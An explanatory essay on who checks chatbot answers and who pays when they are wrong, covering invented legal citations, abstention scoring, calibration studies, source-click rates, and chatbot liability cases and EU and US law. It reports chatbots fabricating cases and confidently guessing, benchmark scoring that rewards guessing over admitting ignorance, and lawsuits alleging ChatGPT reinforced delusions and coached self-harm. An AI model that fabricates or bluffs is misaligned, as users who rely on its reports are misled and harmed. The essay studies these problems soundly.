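The overall numbers are just as hard to interpret. Robert reports that Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The decline is probably smaller than it looks. Subtracting these 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, but Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported only 712 cases in the database in the last days of 2025. Charlotin evidently found more than 200 of the older rulings later, and the counts for recent quarters will probably rise as he finds more.

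Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. But *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations did not become consistently rarer. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The test does not rule out a recent improvement, though, because GPT-5.1 is about a year old.

Sanctions seem unlikely to deter people who may go to court only once in their lives. They don't read rulings against strangers, and many don't learn that chatbots invent cases until a judge tells them. Hundreds of lawyers have also filed invented material, even though they have much more reason to know about the penalties. It might work better to show people a page when they file that links to a free lookup tool and asks them to confirm that they have opened each case. Some courts already require people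 to certify that they have verified their filings. A court could test the page by showing it to a random half of self-represented filers and having its staff look up the citations from both halves.

### Whether the duty is fair

Courts agree that people without lawyers must check their citations, but they differ on how much checking to expect. Arizona holds them to the same standard as lawyers and considers their lack of training only when choosing the penalty. Federal courts are slightly more lenient. The ruling against the Michigan defendant, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), says that everybody must make an inquiry, but that the inquiry a court can reasonably expect "may vary from case to case".

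The case against this duty is that it falls hardest on people with the fewest resources. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) argues that people without lawyers are the least equipped to spot an invented case, because they cannot search commercial databases and often don't know that AI makes things up. Few of them have a real alternative to AI. Owens and colleagues cite an estimate that low-income Americans get inadequate legal help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Willison, considers it a scandal that AI tools have "betrayed" so many of these people.

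But when a judge lets an invented case pass with a warning, the opponent still has to pay the lawyer who searched for it. The opponent may be no richer than the person who cited the case, and had no say in whether anyone used a chatbot.

It seems fairer to expect people without a lawyer to look up the cases they cite than to expect them to interpret those cases correctly. Looking up a case is free, takes about a minute and needs no legal training, so courts can reasonably ask it of everyone, provided they say so before the person files. Deciding what a case means takes a lawyer's skill. Laypeople misread the law long before chatbots existed, and judges usually responded by rejecting the argument. A person who opened every case and honestly misunderstood one has done about as much as a court can fairly expect, even if the misunderstanding came from a chatbot.

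## Checking done by the provider

Suppose a country changes its passport rules and a chatbot gives the old ones to a million travellers. If each spends three minutes checking, they spend 50,000 hours in total, and each has to find the same mistake separately. If the provider spends a hundred hours finding and correcting it, every later user benefits, including people who never check anything.

Few mistakes reach a million people in the same form, and a provider can't correct every rare one by hand. But it can make general changes, such as training the chatbot to decline questions it can't answer, marking doubtful claims, or comparing answers with sources before showing them. Training is mostly a one-off expense, while comparing answers with sources takes time and computing power on every question. A badly designed change affects every user.

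### Why models guess when they don't know

A model abstains when it declines to answer or says it doesn't know instead of guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Wrong answers come partly from the text that models learn from. A person's birthday, for example, follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns from this text, should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

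Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of marking AI tests discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of a test's 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses on those 40, it will score 70 on average, with 30 wrong answers. If it abstains on them, it will score 60, with none wrong.

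Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence level *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering earns more on average than abstaining when

$$q - (1 - q) \times \frac{t}{1 - t} > 0$$

which is true exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. At a confidence level of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point, and the guessing model's score falls to 40 while the other model keeps its 60. At 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points and the guessing model scores −200.

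Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". This gives a company that wants to top the rankings a reason to train its models to guess. But companies choose their own training methods and could penalise wrong answers even if the public tests don't, though their models may then rank lower.

### Results on a test that penalises wrong answers

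Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for a refusal, so a model should expect to gain by answering only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero out of 100, which means they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

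The latest results, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), are much better, although the company has since removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and answered 79% of questions correctly, so it must have got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. When it didn't have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time.

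Google's Gemini 4 Carbon guessed far less. It gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, so it was wrong on at most 4% of the whole test. But its overall score was no higher than 64, so it answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. In an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B guessed least, at 1%. A model can do well on this measure by declining almost every question, which would make it nearly useless.

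Whether a user is better off with more answers or fewer mistakes depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer lost nine points instead of one, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about −29, worse than a model that declined every question.

A refusal also takes up the user's time, because the user then has to look for the answer elsewhere. Suppose this search takes five minutes, and the user would otherwise accept the chatbot's answer unchecked. If a wrong answer would waste ten minutes, the chatbot should decline only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong answer would waste ten hours, it should decline whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 0.8%. The provider often can't tell these users apart, because a traveller with a flight tomorrow and a curious student may type the same question.

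Kalai and colleagues accept that penalties based on real harm would be impractical because they would differ between groups of users. Stating the confidence level in the question partly solves this. In principle, a user could do the same by asking the chatbot to answer only if it is at least 90% sure. This works only if the model can estimate its own certainty, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can. A chatbot can also give a less specific answer, such as "in autumn" instead of an exact date, which may be all the user needs.

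### Confidence signals and flags on doubtful claims

A chatbot can answer and indicate how likely it is to be right, instead of declining. This helps users choose what to check if the stated confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers marked "80% confident" are right.

Common training methods can make calibration worse, because they reward right answers without penalising confident mistakes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a method in which the model states its confidence and is scored on that number as well as on its answer. The penalty is the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is 90% confident in a wrong answer loses 0.81 points, while one that is 30% confident loses 0.09. The method improved accuracy and calibration.

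Users can misunderstand even a well-calibrated confidence score. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One, who believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, said, "So I wouldn't need to do that."

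Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or information about sources, and others had no indicator. The indicators had a small effect on how people judged the chatbot, and this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People had little reason to rely on an indicator once they knew the truth, so the small effect beforehand is the more discouraging result. However, the experiment measured people's opinions, so it can't show whether the indicators led anyone to check the answers that needed checking.

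A provider can flag particular claims to show users more precisely where to look. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Users can recover from a false alarm if they check the flagged claim, but they will lose some correct answers if they simply distrust whatever is flagged.

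Sohn, Hong and Park added "I'm not sure" to some answers in a pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. Participants opened the cited source for 70% of these answers and 30% of the others. The study had only six participants, so the result is at most a reason to run a larger study.

### Comparing answers with sources automatically

A chatbot with web search first determines whether a question needs a search. If so, it writes one or more queries, receives a list of pages, and composes an answer with links to some of them. Before showing the answer, the provider can run a program that splits it into separate claims and tests whether the linked pages support each one. The provider can then correct, remove or flag the claims that fail.

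In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on answers that chatbots had already given. They used conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with new answers to 1,000 of the users' prompts. Only 30% to 46% of claims were supported by the citation directly after them. For many others, the support was in a link elsewhere in the answer or in a page that the chatbot had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything the chatbot had retrieved. Invented links made up only 1% to 2% of citations.

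Many of the unsupported claims were probably still true. But the AI model that graded ChatGPT's claims gave the unsupported ones an average of 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for those the adjacent citation supported. An automatic check like this could therefore help find weaker claims, but it would also make mistakes, since human reviewers agreed with the automated judgements about support in 93% of the cases they examined.

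An automatic check can miss better sources that the answer didn't cite, just as a user who reads only the linked pages can. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a research program built on a model small enough to run on a user's own device. In one setting, the cited papers supported 58% of the program's claims, but the program had found only 40% of the papers it should have cited. A provider that measured only the support for each claim would not have detected the missing papers.

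More searching does not always help. Amani and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat used search on only 140 of 1,000 prompts, which raised the average accuracy of those answers from 2.81 to 3.50. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 used search on 825 prompts, and its answers to them were slightly less accurate with search (3.29) than without it (3.41).

### How often people open the links

Providers could supply links and leave users to compare the answers with the sources. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that, when asked to cite sources, six models included at least one link in 85% to 98% of their answers about the news. Most of the answers therefore looked verifiable, whether or not the links supported them.

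Few people open the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that the gap in clicks remained after accounting for differences between the searches. Both analyses counted only the first three links in each summary, so they may have missed some clicks.

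People report opening links much more often. According to Press Gazette, 42% of people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original sources. The Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026) gives 4% from the same research, but as a share of everyone surveyed, the large majority of whom don't use chatbots for news. The podcast also warns that people may misremember or exaggerate how often they click.

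Even people whose task is to judge an answer seldom open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The highest click rate for any system was about 12%, yet the students' average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

Citing a familiar source can discourage people from clicking through to it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey in which about a third of people felt no need to click if they completely trusted the source. A publishers' association launched the study, and publishers lose visitors when people don't click, but the finding fits the interviews in which people trusted an answer because it cited CNN.

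Page layout also matters. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), people previewed sources far more often than they opened them, and layouts that made sources harder to see or reach seemed to discourage checking. But prominent sources can also make an answer more persuasive. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) found that people agreed more with the claims they read about when the sources stayed visible in a sidebar.

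### What explanations and sources do to reliance

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Every question came with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers included an explanation, three links, or both.

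The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows how many questions people would get right if the AI were right 95% of the time and they followed it at the same rates.

| What the AI provided | People who followed a right answer | People who followed a wrong answer | Questions people would get right with a 95% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65% |
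| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 75% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 71% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. For a very accurate chatbot, including an explanation with the sources gives the best overall result, even though people then accept more of its mistakes. Sources without an explanation do better only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. These figures are only a guide, because people would probably behave somewhat differently with a more accurate AI.

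When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources also raised participants' average confidence in their own answers, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. Those who did spent about a minute longer on each question, and when the AI was wrong, they got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. If opening the source caused the whole difference, it prevented about one in six of the mistakes people would otherwise have made. That is a small benefit for the extra time, especially since the researchers had found that the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. Reading the source should help much more on questions with a single official answer.

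Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People followed 69.7% of the answers with such contradictions and 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. A provider might prefer to remove them before the user sees the answer, but removing them without correcting the answer would make the mistake more convincing.

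### How much a signal reduces the work

Confidence signals and citations could save people work by showing which answers they can safely leave unchecked. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) estimated this saving for regulated financial firms. Four AI models did six document tasks, such as extracting the fees from a fund's terms or checking whether an account balance matched a list of transactions. Each model worked in three ways: doing the task alone, adding citations and a stated confidence for each item, and adding both and then rereading its output to correct it.

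Ahuja assumed that a reviewer would check the least confident items first and stop when fewer than 1% of all items still contained errors. He used half of the cases to set the confidence level below which the reviewer must check an item, and tested that level on the other half.

| How the tool worked | Output needing review | Average time | Times errors stayed within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 9.7 seconds | 20 of 20 |
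| With citations and confidence | 49% | 11.9 seconds | 17 of 20 |
| With an added self-check | 44% | 22.1 seconds | 16 of 20 |

Citations and stated confidence did not make the output more accurate. Accuracy was 96.2% for the plain tool and 94.8% for the other two. The reviewer had less work because the stated confidence gave some indication of where the errors were.

The 100% figure follows largely from Ahuja's method. If a tool doesn't state its confidence, his reviewer cannot rank its output and must check everything. A real reviewer would have other information, such as which tasks the tool does well. Every model extracted fund terms perfectly, so a firm that had tested this could safely check much less of that output, even from the plain tool. The sample was also modest, and four of the six tasks used artificial documents.

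Someone has to test the confidence signal against known answers before anyone can rely on it. A firm can do this with a sample of its own documents, but an individual user has no such sample. A provider could run this test once for millions of people and tell them how often answers at each confidence level are wrong.

The 49% figure doesn't apply to ordinary chatbot users. Ahuja's reviewers start by checking everything, while most chatbot users check only some answers, so a good signal might lead users to check more. A firm can also set one error limit for all its work, but users' stakes vary from question to question. The signal may be weaker for users too. On summaries of real company filings, which resemble ordinary chatbot answers more than fee extraction does, a right item had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

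The tool took more than twice as long with the self-check as without it. If a chatbot's answers took 12 seconds longer, someone who asked ten questions a day would wait an extra two minutes, and even one minute of checking a day was hard to justify. Providers could reduce the delay by checking only answers about subjects such as drug doses and deadlines. They could also show the answer first and correct it afterwards, but the user might have acted on it by then.

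The self-check may also have introduced mistakes. In Ahuja's comparison with the plain tool, accuracy was worse with the self-check in 11 cases and better in four, although chance could explain the difference. A program that looks up a court citation in a database, or compares a dose with an official list, is a better safeguard than a second model because it is more independent of the first model.

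### What only the user can do

The provider can test whether a statement is true, but it may not know whether the statement answers the user's real question. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a person who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Every sentence in the answer could match its source and still be useless to that person. An automatic check also couldn't have helped the headache patient who hadn't mentioned that the pain came on suddenly.

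Even if the chatbot asks about missing facts, the user has to supply them, and sometimes has to find them first, for example by reading a medicine label or checking which fare they bought.

Users also still have to judge the stakes and pick out the claim that matters. An error rate that is acceptable across millions of answers may be too high for one expensive booking, so even an answer marked with high confidence can be worth checking. When a chatbot answers "I don't know", the user has to look elsewhere or wait, because pressing it for a guess would bring back the risk of a wrong answer.

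## Who bears the loss when an unchecked answer is wrong

Some wrong answers will get past both the provider's software and the user, and cause a loss. Unless the law makes someone else pay, whoever suffers the loss bears it. Making the provider pay can give it a reason to prevent similar losses, even though the payment can't undo harm such as a missed flight.

### The least-cost avoider

Legal theorists often ask who could have prevented a harm most cheaply. The idea comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) by Guido Calabresi, an American judge and law professor. As the Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* explains, he argued that this party, the least-cost avoider, should sometimes pay for the harm. Jules Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's book the most important in 50 years on the theory of tort law, which decides when people must compensate others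 for harming them.

If an airline's chatbot gives many customers the same wrong answer about a discount, the airline is the least-cost avoider, because an employee can fix the answer for all of them by correcting the chatbot once. If the airline has to pay for the mistake, it has a reason to correct the chatbot.

Who can most easily prevent a mistake depends on the mistake. Only a provider can train a model to stop inventing birthdays. But only the headache patient knew that the pain had come on suddenly, though a chatbot could have found out by asking. If a chatbot misreads a shop's confusing return policy, the easiest fix might be for the shop to rewrite the page.

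The test works best when one party's precautions make the other's unnecessary. It is harder to apply when both should take some care, and courts rarely know what each precaution would cost. It also leaves out who can best afford the loss. A provider can spread a $5,000 loss over millions of customers, while the same loss could ruin a single customer.

### What the terms of service require

Providers' contracts put most of the loss on users. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply in the United States, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy" before using or sharing it, and they rely on it at their "sole risk". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on any output "without independently confirming" its accuracy. Loyal Agents, a project that compared providers' terms in April 2026, found that xAI also made users responsible and limited its own liability.

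OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses on checking answers make no exception for unimportant questions. Checking every answer would take far too long, so the clauses make more sense as a defence against lawsuits than as advice.

The contracts also limit what a user can recover. OpenAI's limit is $100 or the fees the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's is $100 or six months' fees. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and someone using the free version at most $100. The user would still have to win a claim first. OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration, although users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account or take a small claim to court.

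OpenAI offers Europeans better terms. Its *Europe Terms of Use* still require users to evaluate the output, but the company promises "reasonable skill and care", accepts responsibility for reasonably foreseeable losses, and does not cap its liability to consumers at $100. Users can also sue in their local courts. A traveller in Lyon may therefore have a better claim than one in Chicago who received the same wrong answer.

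A business that builds a customer service chatbot on OpenAI's technology accepts a similar duty. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the business "solely responsible" for evaluating the output. If the chatbot misleads a customer and the customer wins compensation, the business will probably find it hard to recover the money from OpenAI.

### An airline pays for its chatbot's mistake

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of their ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page that said the airline gave no discount after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets to Toronto and back, applied for the discount within a week, and spent months trying to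 get the money.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had carelessly given inaccurate information to someone who reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

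Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers "should have to double-check" one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the bereavement page more than the chatbot. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Under the checking rule, Moffatt should probably have opened the link. Suppose reading the page took two minutes, worth C$0.67 at C$20 an hour, and had a 90% chance of exposing the mistake. With about C$650 at stake, the check was worth making if the chance of an error was above about one in 880. But the airline was still the least-cost avoider. Moffatt had also phoned the airline that day to ask about the size of the discount, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned that it could not be claimed after travel.

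The decision has little authority beyond the case, because the tribunal handles small claims and courts don't have to follow its decisions. Steve Hedley, in an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Air Canada relied on its conditions of carriage but never produced them, so Rivers did not decide whether a well-drafted contract would have protected it. The airline also didn't explain what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt's conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have been choosing from answers that employees had written.

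### A journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

Frederick Riehl, a journalist for AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit. ChatGPT generated a false summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights supporter, of fraud and embezzlement. Riehl didn't publish the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025, Georgia judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

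Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). She relied partly on the warnings, and MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes her finding that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be inaccurate. But Riehl had also admitted that he did not believe the output, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Cason ruled against Walters on other grounds too, including that he had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages.

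A warning can therefore help a provider in court even if it hardly changes what users do. Defamation depends on how a reader would understand a statement, and a warning affects that understanding whether or not the reader checks anything. It is much less clear that a warning would have protected OpenAI if Riehl had believed the story and published it. The ruling came from a trial court in one state, so it does not bind other courts.

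Walters had no way to protect himself. He hadn't seen the warnings or agreed to OpenAI's terms, and he couldn't check an answer he didn't know about. Riehl could have prevented the harm by reading the complaint, which he had to do anyway to write about it. Riehl was probably the least-cost avoider, so the result fits Calabresi's test.

*Moffatt* and *Walters* are consistent because their facts differ. In *Moffatt*, a customer believed Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's own policy and lost money. *Walters* involved a reader who doubted ChatGPT's description of someone else's document and lost nothing. Neither decision covers a traveller who misses a flight after believing ChatGPT's wrong answer about passport rules. No court appears to have ordered the maker of a general chatbot to compensate a user for this kind of loss.

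### AI summaries in search results

Courts have made few rulings on who is liable for false AI answers (Techdirt, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026). The most important one in 2026 came from Munich, after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, falsely linked two local publishers to scams (Jacqueline So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own words and held the company directly liable for them.

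A search engine that only lists other people's pages usually has more legal protection than the people who wrote them. Under the Munich ruling, Google loses that protection when it writes a new statement from those pages. Stanciuc (2026) suggests in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the decision could affect every AI answer engine if it stands. Google said it would appeal, so the decision may not stand (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

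The result makes sense under Calabresi's test. Everyone who searched for the publishers could have compared the summary with its sources, but people rarely open those links. Google could correct each false statement once, at least after the publishers complained. But the ruling protects people whom a summary describes falsely, so a user who loses money by following a wrong summary would need a different legal claim.

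### The European Union's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updates the EU's rules on who pays when a defective product hurts someone. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including online software, and treats companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers.

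Under strict liability, the injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can make the proof easier when the technology is too complex for the victim to investigate. A company can't use a contract to limit this liability, so a $100 limit would have no effect on such a claim. A warning alone doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. However, a court may reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault, so a provider might argue that an injured user should have checked the answer.

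The directive covers death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It does not cover financial loss that doesn't result from one of these harms, so the shopper who cannot return the headphones and the traveller who misses a flight would have to rely on contract law or other national rules.

Lawmakers have traditionally kept purely financial loss out of strict product liability because there could be so much of it. One wrong answer about a tax deadline could cost thousands of people different amounts of money, and under strict liability the company would have to pay all of them however careful it had been. Another argument is that a buyer and a seller can agree in advance, by contract, who takes such a risk, but this is weaker for chatbot users, who can't negotiate the terms.

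Even when a wrong answer causes physical injury, it may not count as a defect. The directive's introductory text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, distinguishes software from information and states that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. A chatbot is software, but users receive information from it.

The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old rules in its 2021 *Krone* judgment. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly recommended covering painful joints with grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper.

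Providers can argue that a chatbot's health tip is just like the newspaper's. An injured user can reply that the newspaper only printed a person's mistake, while the chatbot's software produced the mistake itself. The directive's introductory text supports the user to some extent, because it recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". But a program can run exactly as its developers intended and still produce a false sentence. The man who poisoned himself with bromide suffered injuries of a kind that the directive covers, but a European court would first have to decide whether ChatGPT's answer was part of a product. The Court of Justice may not settle that question for years.

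### American states sue OpenAI

State governments in the United States have used a different kind of law, accusing OpenAI of deceiving consumers about how safe or reliable ChatGPT is. Florida sued first, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes ads in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, fix cars and manage people's health care, and alleges that the ads do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. It also cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

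OpenAI can reply that it warns users about mistakes in the notice and in its terms, but people who believe the advertisements have less reason to follow the notice.

Florida also alleges that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm, which is part of the usual American test for an unfair business practice. A judge may therefore have to decide whether checking ChatGPT's answers is a reasonable way to avoid harm. Florida overstates some of the evidence in its complaint. It claims that, in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, AI misdiagnosed people as often as they would have misdiagnosed themselves, but the participants, not the models, chose the final diagnoses.

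In October 2026, eight more states filed separate suits: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches people to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking it tests ChatGPT adequately for safety (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). California sued in November, again alleging deceptive safety claims (KSBY News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

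OpenAI responded to the October suits by citing its "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It conceded that no system can be perfect and offered to work with states on industry-wide rules. This response addresses the claims about children better than the claim that its advertising overstates ChatGPT's reliability.

These suits mostly concern much worse harms than a wrong return policy. If the states win, judges may order OpenAI to pay penalties or change its advertising, but that would not create a general right to compensation for wrong answers. Private suits bear more directly on compensation. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes one that accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.

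### Whether protected users grow careless

If providers had to pay for wrong answers, users might check even less. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss. The United Kingdom has tested this with bank customers since October 2024, when it began requiring payment firms to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money from their own accounts. The American refund rule generally doesn't cover these people.

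The scheme leaves some of the risk with customers. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, victims can claim at most £85,000, and firms can usually deduct up to £100 and can refuse people who were "particularly careless". The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that losses to these scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. Firms reimbursed 65% of the losses, up from 54%. The evaluation found no evidence that customers had become less cautious. Firms rejected about 4% of claims for lack of caution. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which runs the scheme and commissioned the evaluation, reports a rate of 3% for the first 18 months.

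A low rejection rate is weak evidence that customers were careful. Firms told the evaluators that even when they thought a customer had been careless, they found it hard to reject the claim on that ground. The survey evidence is no stronger. Finextra's *PSR says APP reimbursement rules are promoting vigilance, not complacency* reports that reimbursed victims felt more vigilant, but being tricked would probably make anyone more vigilant, with or without a refund.

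Only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025. People can't become careless because of protection they have never heard of, so moral hazard could still increase as awareness spreads. The number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly in lower-value scams such as fake sales. This might be an early sign of carelessness, but it could also reflect a change in tactics, since Frontier Economics found some evidence that fraudsters were asking victims for several small payments instead of one large one.

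The results are better evidence that the firms changed their behaviour. Payment firms improved their monitoring and delayed more suspicious payments, and many said the reimbursement rule was a reason. Among firms receiving stolen money, the five with the highest fraud rates cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. Unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway, so the policy may not explain the whole difference. Some fraudsters also seem to have switched to payments outside the scheme, such as international payments, where losses from scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

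Moral hazard should be a smaller problem for chatbots in at least one respect, because many users already skip most checks and so have less caution to lose. Compensation also wouldn't undo a missed funeral or restore a patient's health, so people have a reason to be careful whoever pays.

False claims could be a bigger problem. A bank can see that a payment left an account, but a provider can't easily tell whether a user relied on an answer. Someone who had already made an expensive mistake could question a chatbot until it gave matching advice, then claim to have followed it. British firms rejected only 0.2% of claims as fraud by the customer, although some suspected the true figure was higher.

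### What provider liability could cost users

Providers would probably pass the cost of compensation on to users. If wrong answers cost the average user $30 a year, a provider that had to pay for all of them would need at least $30 more in annual revenue per user, a 12.5% increase for someone paying $20 a month. Free users would have to start paying or see more advertising. In return, everyone would be insured against wrong answers, but people who check carefully would subsidise those who do not.

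Handling claims would add to the cost. In Britain, payment firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud, processing claims and following the new reimbursement rules. With about 200,000 reimbursable claims a year, that is roughly £220 to £280 each. The benefit can still exceed the cost because the average reimbursement is more than £1,000 and the rules also prevent some scams. Payment Expert's *UK's APP fraud rules branded an 'expensive refund mechanism'* (2026) reports that critics consider the scheme too expensive for what it does. If an AI provider spent even a tenth as much on each claim, compensating someone for a $40 pair of headphones would hardly be worthwhile.

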